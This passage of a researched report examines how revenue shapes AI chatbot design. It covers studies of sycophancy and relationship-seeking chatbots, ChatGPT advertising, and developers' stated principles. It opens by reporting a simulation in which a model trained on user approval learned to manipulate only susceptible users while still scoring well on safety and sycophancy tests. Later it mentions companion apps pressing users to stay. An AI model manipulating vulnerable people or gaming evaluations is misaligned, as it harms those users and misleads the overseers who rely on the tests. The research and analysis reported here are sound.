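| How the chatbot responds | Thumbs-up from the 98 | Thumbs-up from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
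| Encouragement only for the two | 98 | 2 | 100 |

A model scores highest by being honest with all of these people if it can't tell them apart, and by treating the two differently if it can. A company's dashboard would show the harm to those two people as a two-point rise in user satisfaction.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this and only partly succeeded. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from that data worked better in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

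The experiment was artificial. Nobody knows how closely the simulated ratings resemble those of real people, and the susceptible users had descriptions that made them easy to identify. Unlike ChatGPT's training, the experiment's training relied on approval alone, and the model was tiny compared with today's leading models. However, Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective.

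Later evidence supports some of the simulation's assumptions. OpenAI's April update and the ratings from Claude's users both suggest that real people sometimes reward replies that may harm them. However, severe vulnerability appeared in about 0.3% of Claude conversations, well below the 2% in the simulation.

Neither episode shows that a commercial model has learned to single out susceptible people. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment in conversations with vulnerable users, but those users may simply have asked for more validation. A developer could test this by sending a model the same request with different details about the user's state of mind and comparing the replies, since an average across all users would hide any difference.

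### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure that something gives, from "wanting", the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person may want a drug more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a friendly chatbot can separate them in the same way.

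The team, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, worked with Llama-3.1-70B, a larger open model from Meta. They changed its behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the vector made the model joke more, express more emotion and show more personal interest in the user, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They multiplied the vector by different amounts to vary the strength of the effect, producing five versions of the chatbot.

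They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to one of the versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks, about either emotional matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one.

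| Measure | Difference for relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful it was, over the month | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after the month | No detectable difference |
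| Social health after the month | No detectable difference |

People found the friendlier versions less engaging over time, while they grew to like the colder ones more. Yet sadness at the end of conversations increased over the four weeks, and it increased faster with the friendlier versions. The friendlier versions also slightly improved people's mood just after each conversation, but this effect faded too.

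The study found no effect on emotional health, and its estimate is precise enough to make that informative. Plausible effects range from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which excludes a gain or loss as large as the 0.09 that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook for four weeks. The study could not exclude a benefit of that size for social health.

A firm that compared these chatbots after one session would overestimate the long-run appeal of friendliness almost threefold. After a month, the friendlier versions were still slightly ahead, so giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI has promised, would have reduced the error in this case without changing the firm's choice.

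Moderately friendly versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, while the friendliest put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was slightly less relationship-seeking than the versions that produced the most attachment. The researchers suggest that developers may have reached this level by training on first impressions, though the trend doesn't establish its cause.

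The evidence that wanting and liking diverge is weaker than the evidence that novelty fades. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and some sadness at a goodbye is ordinary. The team classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, but about a quarter would have fallen into that group if both trends had been random noise. The comparison between versions is stronger evidence, with about one more person showing this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

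The study also required people to return each weekday, so it could not measure whether they would have chosen to. Its closest measure was whether people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye at the end. Overall, 44% did, but so did many users of the coldest version, and the average difference between friendly and cold versions was not significant.

Participants found the friendly versions more engaging but not more helpful. This result is more encouraging for developers who rely on ratings, because participants could distinguish a pleasant chatbot from a useful one when asked about each separately, whereas a single thumbs-up mixes the two. Asking about quality doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated a chatbot that agreed with them higher in quality.

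### Time spent with ChatGPT

The finding that ChatGPT's heaviest users had the worst outcomes comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

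People used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. Those who used it more were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more use meant more benefit.

However, people chose how long to talk to ChatGPT, and scores from the start of the study can't account for everything that happened later. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier because of the breakup.

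The randomly assigned conditions provide a stronger test, but the reported results changed between versions of the paper. The March 2025 version reported that people who used a voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who spent the same amount of time with text. This comparison is doubtful because the voices also led people to talk for longer. People who talk for ten minutes a day by voice may differ from those who do so by text, so matching them on time can reintroduce some of the bias that random assignment removed. The later version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on well-being and emphasises the worse outcomes among people who chose to use ChatGPT more.

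People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 5.6 with the neutral one. The trial found no clear sign that the expressive voice was better for users, but a product team that saw only these usage figures might conclude that it was.

Participants were, on average, slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but the trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Such a group is needed because loneliness can fall without one, as it did among control participants in the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. People in that experiment who had just talked to the companion were less lonely than the control group on most days, so the companion seems to have helped for a while, but by less than a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

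The two month-long trials also had different results for personal conversations. In their March version, Fang and colleagues reported that people who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations raised reliance by almost 9 points out of 100 compared with political ones, and that emotional health was slightly worse after a month of them. The difference may be partly because Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance, and people have more chances to do that after discussing their marriage than after discussing tax policy.

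Emotional conversations may not have done harm, either. People who had emotional conversations with the chatbot for a month ended up about as well as people who had talked to it once, while those who discussed politics did better. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-conversation study, so the surprising finding about political discussion needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

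Four weeks is also too short to show whether people gradually stop calling their friends. Nearly all the outcomes in these trials are people's own reports, and none of the trials asked their friends. This matters because a chatbot may change how people judge themselves as well as how they live. Someone whose chatbot has told them for a month that they handle conflict well may report better relationships while their friends would report worse ones.

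### Choosing a long-run measure

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI firms offer at least one opt-in mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being, using delayed outcomes such as whether people regretted a decision or made progress towards their goals. Users would choose whether the chatbot acted as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it, which answers much of the worry about paternalism.

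In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" to describe training models on immediate satisfaction while neglecting later effects. They compare short-term benefits with possible long-term harms in four areas: thinking, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and control. For example, they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first but expertise gradually eroded. A doctor who rated the tool after each task might have given it the highest rating throughout.

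Many of the harms Denton and colleagues list are only possible ones. Kirk and colleagues' trial found no effect of a friendlier chatbot on emotional health after a month. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that companion chatbots may have lasting benefits for people who already have some social contact, and that training is only one cause of the problems they describe.

Training on delayed outcomes is difficult. If someone has 300 conversations with a chatbot over six months and then reports that they are glad they changed careers, the developer has to work out which replies helped, and how much of the result was due to a good manager or a supportive partner. Anderson and colleagues call this a "credit-assignment problem" and note that training tends to favour whichever signal is plentiful. Follow-up surveys are also skewed, because people who gave up on the product are the least likely to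 answer.

Even if developers solved this, someone would still have to decide what to measure. The studies of flattery, friendly chatbots and Claude each defined benefit differently. Cheng and colleagues looked at willingness to repair a relationship, which is usually good but can be dangerous for someone whose partner is abusive. Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires about anxiety, depression and loneliness. Sharma and colleagues asked whether people's beliefs were accurate and their actions true to their own values. They also accept that users may approve of handing over decisions out of a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Someone happy to let a chatbot plan every meal and write every email could do well on the questionnaires and badly on Sharma and colleagues' measure.

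Long-term measures can also reward flattery. A chatbot can reduce regret by helping someone make a better decision, or by assuring them afterwards that a bad one was wise. It can increase progress towards goals by suggesting easier ones. Anderson and colleagues write that their proposal does not depend on any one philosophy of well-being, but to train a model, a developer has to turn some idea of well-being into a score.

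The choice of measure is another way revenue can influence what counts as benefit. A firm with several reasonable measures could pick one that improves with use, such as how lonely people feel right after a conversation, over one that might worsen, such as how often they see friends. This would be harder if the firm published its measures before seeing the results and let outside researchers collect the data. Users could also state at the start what they hoped to gain and report months later whether they had gained it.

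An optional mode would still miss some of the people who most need it. Most of the Claude users who had come to believe in conspiracies thought the chatbot had helped them see the truth, so they would have had little reason to switch on a mode that questioned their beliefs.

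## Advertising in ChatGPT and what AI developers say they optimise for

Between August 2025 and January 2026, OpenAI made three statements about what it counts as good for its users. It then began selling advertising in ChatGPT. Because the statements came before the advertising income, readers can check whether OpenAI's account of user benefit changed when its business did. They can also compare that account with what Anthropic, Google and Meta say.

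### OpenAI's aims before advertising

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it wanted people to get help and then get back to their lives. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. The reminder had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither suited someone who wanted to stop because the conversation had been useless.

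This position was easy for OpenAI to take in August 2025, when ChatGPT had no ads and longer conversations only added to its costs.

The same post also treats daily, weekly and monthly return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. The two standards can conflict. One person might ask ChatGPT to explain a blood test, understand the answer and have no need to return for three months. Another might ask about the same harmless symptom every night because the reassurance wears off by morning. The first person has done what they came to do, but the second adds far more to the daily user count, which OpenAI's staff reportedly had a target to raise that autumn.

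OpenAI denied any conflict. "Our goals are aligned with yours," it wrote, arguing that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe for the long term. This is true, but people also keep subscriptions for other reasons.

### The promise made for Sora

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, a social app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. In his blog post *Sora 2*, Altman set an unusually demanding test for the app: most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without it. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the service.

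Under Altman's test, people would compare their lives with a life without the product, so it relied on the preferences they endorsed instead of their behaviour. Facebook had set no such test for its 2018 ranking. Altman used the phrase "time well spent", but added that OpenAI didn't want to be paternalistic about what it meant and that the app would help someone who truly wanted to scroll and be angry.

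Altman did not say who would be asked, so OpenAI could affect the result of the test by choosing whom to survey. Suppose 100 people join, 70 leave within six months, and 20 of the remaining 30 say that their lives are better. The app passes with 67% if OpenAI surveys only current users, but fails with 20% if it counts everyone who joined and those who left saw no benefit. People are also poor judges of how the last six months would have gone without the app.

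OpenAI said in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that the Sora app would periodically poll users about their well-being, and that its feed would favour creating videos over watching them and would not optimise for time spent. Gizmodo objected that creating videos is also time spent in the app. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists views, likes, comments and remixes among the feed's ranking signals, which is much the same data that other feeds use.

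OpenAI's launch post for Sora also said that "a lot of problems with other apps stem from the monetization model" because it rewards decisions that are bad for users. The company's only plan for making money from Sora was to charge for extra videos when demand was high. Axios' *Meta and OpenAI lean into social AI video* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied having any current plan for ads in the app.

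Nobody learned whether Sora would have passed. OpenAI announced its closure on March 24, 2026, six days before the first users reached six months, and shut it down on April 26. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), new downloads fell by 32% in December. In The Verge's *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, Field (2026) wrote that the app seemed to have used a massive amount of computing power without earning enough to justify it. OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from its well-being polls.

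The blogger Reece (2026) compared Altman's promise with Sora's closure and approved of the decision not to delay. But the closure is not evidence that OpenAI would give up a product for users' sake, because Sora was losing money and popularity anyway. The promise would have meant more if Sora had been profitable and the polls had gone badly.

### A year of advertising

Altman once called advertising a "last resort", according to Storyboard18. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test ads in the United States. The ads would appear below answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans would have no ads.

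OpenAI published five principles with the announcement:

- Advertising supports the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and are always separate and labelled.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalised ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them.
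- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience above revenue.

Go customers already see ads even though they pay, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that the fourth principle lets OpenAI put ads in other paid plans as long as one plan has none.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the free plan could opt out of ads by accepting fewer free messages a day. Within six weeks, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. On May 5, OpenAI added pay-per-click pricing and let American businesses buy ads without going through its sales staff.

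By August 31 the rate was $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and the company still cited this figure in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21 ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

The August rate of $1 billion a year is about $83 million a month. The Daily Upside reports that in April OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. Even if ads had earned at the August rate since launch, they would have brought in less than $0.6 billion by the end of August. To reach $2.5 billion, OpenAI would have needed to average nearly six times the August rate for the rest of the year.

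Advertising also brings in only about a dollar a year per user so far ($1 billion spread over more than a billion weekly users), whereas a Go subscriber in the United States brings in $96. OpenAI therefore still gains much more by persuading a user to subscribe than by showing them a few more ads. Any effect of ads on ChatGPT's design may not become visible until advertising earns a larger share of the company's income.

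### What a view, a click and a purchase reward

OpenAI first sold ads by the view, at a launch price of about $60 per thousand views. The Keyword reported in April that the price had fallen to between $15 and $40. When ads are sold by the click, the advertiser pays only if someone clicks. PPC Land reports recommended starting bids of $3 to $5 per click.

People click on 0.91% of ChatGPT ads, according to figures The Keyword reported in the spring. At that rate, a thousand views produce about nine clicks, worth $27 to $46. This is close to what OpenAI was charging for a thousand views, so the switch to charging per click need not have changed its total income much, although it did change which conversations are valuable to the company.

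The table shows the average income from three invented conversations, at $25 per thousand views or $4 per click.

| Conversation | Ads shown | Chance of a click | Income if paid by the view | Income if paid by the click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evening's chat about a television series | 40 | 1% | $1.00 | $0.04 |
| Choosing new running shoes | 4 | 10% | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Finding out that the old shoes are still fine | 2 | 0.5% | $0.05 | $0.02 |

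When advertisers pay per view, the long chat is worth ten times as much to OpenAI as the shopping trip. When they pay per click, the shopping trip is worth more, because people who intend to buy are more likely to click. A long conversation still offers more chances to click, so length still matters, but OpenAI now has more to gain from a conversation that turns to shopping. The person who was saved the price of a pair of shoes may have benefited most, but earns OpenAI almost nothing under either system.

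OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) defends charging by the click because a click can show that an ad was relevant and "helped someone move forward". Nine months earlier, the company had said it did not want to measure success by clicks. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one was about the assistant and the later one was about ads. But OpenAI began to treat clicks as evidence of help when it began charging for them, and its January principles had ruled out optimising for time spent but not for clicks.

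By August, advertisers in most ChatGPT campaigns paid per click or used bidding designed to produce a result such as a sale. A purchase takes more thought than a click, so it is better evidence of what someone wants. But it doesn't show whether the buyer was happy with the purchase a month later, and OpenAI has not described any measure of regret or refunds.

OpenAI's main protection against these incentives is to keep ads and answers apart. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, while ChatGPT writes its answer, a separate system with its own models and code reads the conversation, searches for suitable ads and holds an auction. The choice of ad doesn't feed back into the answer, and if the ad system is too slow, the answer appears without an ad. The article notes that this is OpenAI's own description and that there is no independent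 evidence that the separation holds.

Even a perfect separation of this kind blocks only one way that revenue can affect answers. It would stop a shoe company's bid from changing what ChatGPT tells a runner, but managers could still compare two new versions in an A/B test and release the one whose users had more conversations that advertisers would pay to appear beside. No advertiser would have influenced any particular answer, and OpenAI would have kept its promise about time spent.

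### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the week the tests began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* (2026). She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles, but she worried that later ones would not, because the company was building a business that would give it strong reasons to override its own rules. She does not think advertising is immoral, and she accepts that AI is expensive and that ads can help pay for it.

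Hitzig thought the danger was greater than on earlier platforms because people had confided their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to chatbots. They did so partly because they thought they were talking to something with no motive of its own. She cited Facebook as a precedent, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and later abandoned or weakened those commitments.

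She also rejected the choice between advertising and an assistant that only the rich can afford. She suggested that businesses that use AI to replace expensive work could pay a surcharge to fund free access, or that OpenAI could accept ads but give an independent body binding power over how people's conversations are used. Either proposal would change who benefits or who decides, whereas OpenAI's principles leave OpenAI with both the benefits and the decisions.

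One precedent is weak evidence for a forecast, and other firms have kept such rules for a long time. Many newspapers have relied on advertising for generations and still published reports that their advertisers disliked. But their editors' careers depended on independence, and readers could see what was printed. A chatbot's answers are private and differ between users, so a gradual change would be harder to notice.

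OpenAI's executives have answered this kind of objection by appealing to trust and access. In October 2026 Samantha Jacobson, who runs its advertising partnerships, told an industry conference that consumer trust was the most important thing and that OpenAI would protect it even at the expense of revenue. She said ads fund access for people who will not pay for ChatGPT. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* compares her pledge with earlier ones, including the privacy promises over which Facebook settled with the FTC in 2011, and predicts that people will judge OpenAI by what happens when its revenue target gets harder to hit.

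The argument about access is a good one, because advertising gives a student who can't spare $8 a month more messages and perhaps a better model. The argument about trust rests on evidence that outsiders haven't seen. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and few dismissals of ads, and in August it said its measures had remained strong, but it gave no figures either time. A low dismissal rate may only mean that people ignore the ads.

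Since then OpenAI has relaxed several of the terms on which it introduced advertising.

| Terms at the start | Later terms |
|---|---|
| Only logged-in adults would see ads | By May, advertisers could also reach logged-out users in the United States |
| Ads would match the current conversation | From February, past chats and responses to earlier ads also counted |
| Advertisers would receive totals of views and clicks | By May, they could also measure purchases and sign-ups after an ad |
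| OpenAI would prevent narrow targeting | From May 14, advertisers could upload their own audience lists |
| Ads would appear below answers | By November, they also appeared while ChatGPT generated an image |

None of these changes clearly breaks one of the five principles. OpenAI had called the first version a test and said that it would develop new formats, so much of this is the ordinary growth of an advertising business. But some of the changes weaken the original protections. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reports that ads were extended to logged-out users, and OpenAI has far less information for predicting whether someone without an account is under 18. The ads were also supposed to be helpful because they were relevant, but in Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026), a user who was shown a pet food ad during image generation says that his conversation had nothing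 to do with dogs. This is weak evidence, since it is only one ad.

Hitzig predicted that OpenAI would override its rules. So far, OpenAI has mostly loosened the details around them, which is consistent with both her prediction and OpenAI keeping its word.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, when it promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep advertising out of Claude. It argued that even ads shown beside an answer would give the company a reason to care about how long people stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. In its example, when someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can explore stress or habits, whereas ad funding adds a reason to look for something to sell.

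Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, applies a similar standard. Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It may be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging, where we return because the friend adds something to our lives. Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, for example when someone asks for a finished program and doesn't want to learn programming.

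Refusing ads also suits Anthropic's business. It sells subscriptions and business access, and has fewer free users than OpenAI to show ads to. It promoted the decision in Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots for slipping advertisements into personal advice. Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had ruled out ads of that kind, and said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people.

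Anthropic still has engagement-based revenue without advertising. It earns more from subscriptions when it keeps customers, and many business customers pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so their bills rise with use. A coding assistant may earn Anthropic more if it takes three attempts over a task it could have finished in one, at least until the customer changes supplier. The constitution also describes an aim rather than a result. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic's own preference model sometimes favoured replies with more potential to weaken the user's judgment. Anthropic could also reverse its promise about ads, since it said only that it would explain its reasons if it did.

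Google has been more cautious in its promises. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, said in January 2026 that there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app, which does not rule them out later. He also said he was surprised OpenAI had moved so early. Google could wait because it earns enormous sums from advertising in Search.

Google's handling of AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search, shows how little such statements bind the company. In March 2026 Google said that there were no ads for people who connected apps such as Gmail to AI Mode, that this wasn't changing "right now", and that it expected ads to come. It began testing them in October, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. Google says that it won't base ads directly on a person's inbox or photo library, but it may choose ads using the summaries, excerpts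 and inferences that AI Mode can draw from them to personalise its answers.

Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors that the company was showing more ads in AI Mode because AI Mode had been earning less. Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%* quotes him on bringing ads to more users and questions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* reports that ads in the United States now also accompany follow-up questions. Ads on follow-up questions weaken the "fortunate incentives" that Harris saw in Google in 2013, because the company now gains when people stay and ask again.

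Meta has made the least effort to separate its assistant from advertising. It announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with the assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who discusses hiking with it might see ads for boots. Meta excluded sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, and did not at first apply the change in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, people who used the assistant could not opt out.

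A Meta chatbot can therefore make money without showing ads. Its revenue depends less on how long people talk than on how much they reveal about what they might buy. Meta presents the result as more relevant recommendations, which fits Zuckerberg's view that people use what is valuable to them. Meta has at least told users how the conversations serve its business.

The four companies' stated principles on advertising match their sources of income fairly closely. The developer with no advertising business describes ads as incompatible with a trustworthy assistant. OpenAI, which needed to pay for hundreds of millions of free users, describes ads as a way to widen access. Google and Meta, which have relied on advertising revenue for two decades, describe ads as helpful. Each company may be sincere, and a company might have chosen its business model because of its principles. We would expect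 this pattern if revenue biased what companies count as benefiting users, but four companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

### Which promises outsiders can check

Some of these promises are easy to check, and some depend on records that only the developer holds.

| Promise | What would show it broken | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI always offers a paid plan without ads; Claude carries none | Ads in every ChatGPT plan, or any in Claude | Anyone |
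| Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers | Answers that favour advertisers' products | Outsiders, if the effect is large |
| Meta does not use sensitive chats to target ads | New accounts see medical ads after discussing an illness with the chatbot | Outsiders, in part |
| Advertisers do not see ChatGPT conversations | Text from a chat reaches an advertiser | Outsiders, in part, by inspecting what an ad's tracking code sends |
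| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent | Launch decisions, targets or bonuses that depend on time spent | Staff, courts and regulators |
| Anthropic does not train Claude to increase engagement | Training rewards or launch decisions that favour more use | Staff, courts and regulators |

Researchers could test whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers by using the option to refuse them. They could ask the same 1,000 shopping questions from free accounts with and without ads, and count how often ChatGPT recommends an advertiser's product to each group. A difference between 20% and 25% would stand out from chance, but one between 20% and 21% would not, although it could be worth a great deal to advertisers. The test would also miss any influence of advertising on the model itself, because both groups would use the same model. Detecting that influence would require comparing ChatGPT's recommendations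 with independent product reviews over several years.

Outsiders can also look for signs that assistants are optimised for time spent by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' farewell test with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's assistant every few months. A rise in attempts to prolong the conversation would be a reason to investigate, though it would not establish why the replies had changed.

Only someone with access to a company's internal decisions can check them. Meta's settlement with the American states gives an independent auditor that access for its younger users, but OpenAI's advertising principles don't provide for an auditor. OpenAI does use outside firms to check ad placement. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* describes trials in which the verification firms DoubleVerify and IAS help keep brands' ads away from unsuitable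 conversations. Advertisers can therefore get independent evidence about where their ads appear, but users have to take OpenAI's word that the answer above an ad was written for their benefit.

Advertising incentives will matter more if the assistant starts to shop for users. In December 2026 OpenAI extended "dots", an assistant that makes unprompted suggestions and can buy things once the user approves, to all Plus subscribers. The company told Digiday that it does not use information from dots to target ads, and that it was concentrating on the service itself before considering ads there (*OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*). The analyst Debra Aho Williamson expects ads aimed at such assistants from 2027, and thinks OpenAI should have to disclose the incentives behind them. A label below an answer showing which part is paid for would be little use to someone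 who sees only the one pair of shoes the assistant has picked.

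## What the cases share and whether they show bias

The firms in these cases told people how they would benefit, then often judged that benefit by measures that also predicted income. The table compares eight decisions.

| Case | Revenue | Claimed benefit | Measure used | Warning | Decision | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone timers, 2018 | Device sales, app fees, ads | Control over one's time | Minutes per app | Harris said that app designs exploited human weaknesses | Added limits that users can dismiss | Little |
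| Facebook's ranking, 2018 | Ads | Contact with friends | MSI points | Users reported worse feeds; staff linked clicks to negative comments | Kept MSI and limited it slowly | Some viewing time |
| Instagram's like counts, 2019–21 | Ads | Less pressure on teenagers | Surveys of well-being and social comparison | Visible counts encouraged comparison | Left counts visible unless users hid them | Little |
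| Project Mercury, 2019–20 | Ads | Connection | Surveys after a week away | People felt better without Facebook | Ended the study | None until the lawsuits |
| Companion apps, 2023–25 | Subscriptions, extras, ads | Company, care or fun | At Chai, further messages and return visits | Users said they wanted to leave | Five of six apps sometimes pressed users to stay | None known |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Subscriptions | Helpful answers | Thumbs ratings, A/B tests | Specialists thought it felt off | Released it, then withdrew it | Bad publicity |
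| Sora, 2025–26 | Charges for extra videos | A better life after six months | Polls of users | Unknown, as OpenAI published no poll results | Closed the app | None, as the app was losing money |
| Ads in ChatGPT, 2026 | Ads, subscriptions | Wider access, relevant offers | Clicks, sales, trust measures | Hitzig resigned | Expanded to 89 countries | None so far |

Many of these decisions drew attention because someone leaked documents, sued or complained, so the table is not a fair sample and can't show how often firms act this way. A firm that quietly dropped a harmful feature would rarely appear in it.

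### A common sequence and its exceptions

Several of the cases follow a similar sequence. A firm starts with a plausible idea of what is good for people and picks a measure of it that also predicts growth or income. When evidence against the measure emerges, the firm holds that evidence to a higher standard than it applied to the measure.

Facebook's 2018 ranking follows this order most closely, and the company tested the idea behind it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, draw on leaked documents and a workshop with staff from seven platforms. They report that in 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. The survey found no difference in general well-being.

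Burke and Kraut's research gave little reason to expect an effect on well-being, because the small gains they found were associated with dozens of extra comments from close friends, and a ranking change probably brings most people far fewer. The survey also doesn't suggest that MSI hurt people on average. In another test that year, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. But Facebook had justified the ranking by its effect on well-being, and after failing to detect that effect, it kept using MSI to decide which fixes to accept.

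Cunningham and colleagues also give figures that help reconcile the two accounts of Instagram's hidden like counts. Hiding the counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and did not change general well-being. Instagram then let users choose. According to an internal document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid their counts when the setting was off by default, whereas 35% kept them hidden when it was on by default. Most people ended up with visible counts either way, so Instagram had some grounds for its decision. But the default determined the outcome for about a third of users, so a firm that sets the default partly determines what its users appear to prefer.

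Other decisions do not follow this sequence. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days and later released a less flattering model. Meta's researchers helped publish experiments in which people felt slightly better after leaving its platforms. Facebook awarded points for angry reactions for three years, but activity did not fall when it stopped, so the delay looks more like inertia than greed. Advertising in ChatGPT has not yet reached the stage of contrary evidence, because outsiders have no data on whether it has made the answers worse.

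### Why a profitable account deserves less trust

Even when nobody can prove that revenue biased a particular decision, there is a general argument for giving less weight to a firm's view of what is good for its users.

1. A firm adopts an account of users' good, for example that people benefit from commenting on each other's posts.
2. The firm would have adopted this account whether or not it was true, because the account suited its business.
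3. If someone would have adopted a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is no evidence for it.
4. So the firm's adoption of the account is no evidence for it, and anyone who believed it on the firm's word should go back to the other evidence.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, separates two premises that such arguments need: a claim about what caused the belief, and a claim that causes of this kind do not track the truth. Step 2 contains both premises, with revenue as the cause.

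Philosophers also debate how to respond to irrelevant influences on belief, such as upbringing. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), G. A. Cohen observed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about meaning, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. Cohen, who went to Oxford and accepted the distinction, thought he would have rejected it had he gone to Harvard. This is unsettling because where someone studied has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound. Vavova (2018), in *Irrelevant Influences*, argues that learning of such an influence should lower our confidence only to the extent that it gives us good independent reason to think we are mistaken. A financial stake meets this condition more easily than a choice of university, because experiments such as those on lawsuits show which way a stake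 pushes people's judgment.

Few firms are completely indifferent to the truth, so step 2 is usually true only to a degree. Suppose we initially think a profitable account is as likely to be true as false, and that a firm would adopt it 90% of the time if it were true. How much we learn when the firm adopts it depends on how often the firm would adopt it if it were false.

| Chance that the firm adopts the account if it is false | Our confidence after the firm adopts it |
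|---|---|
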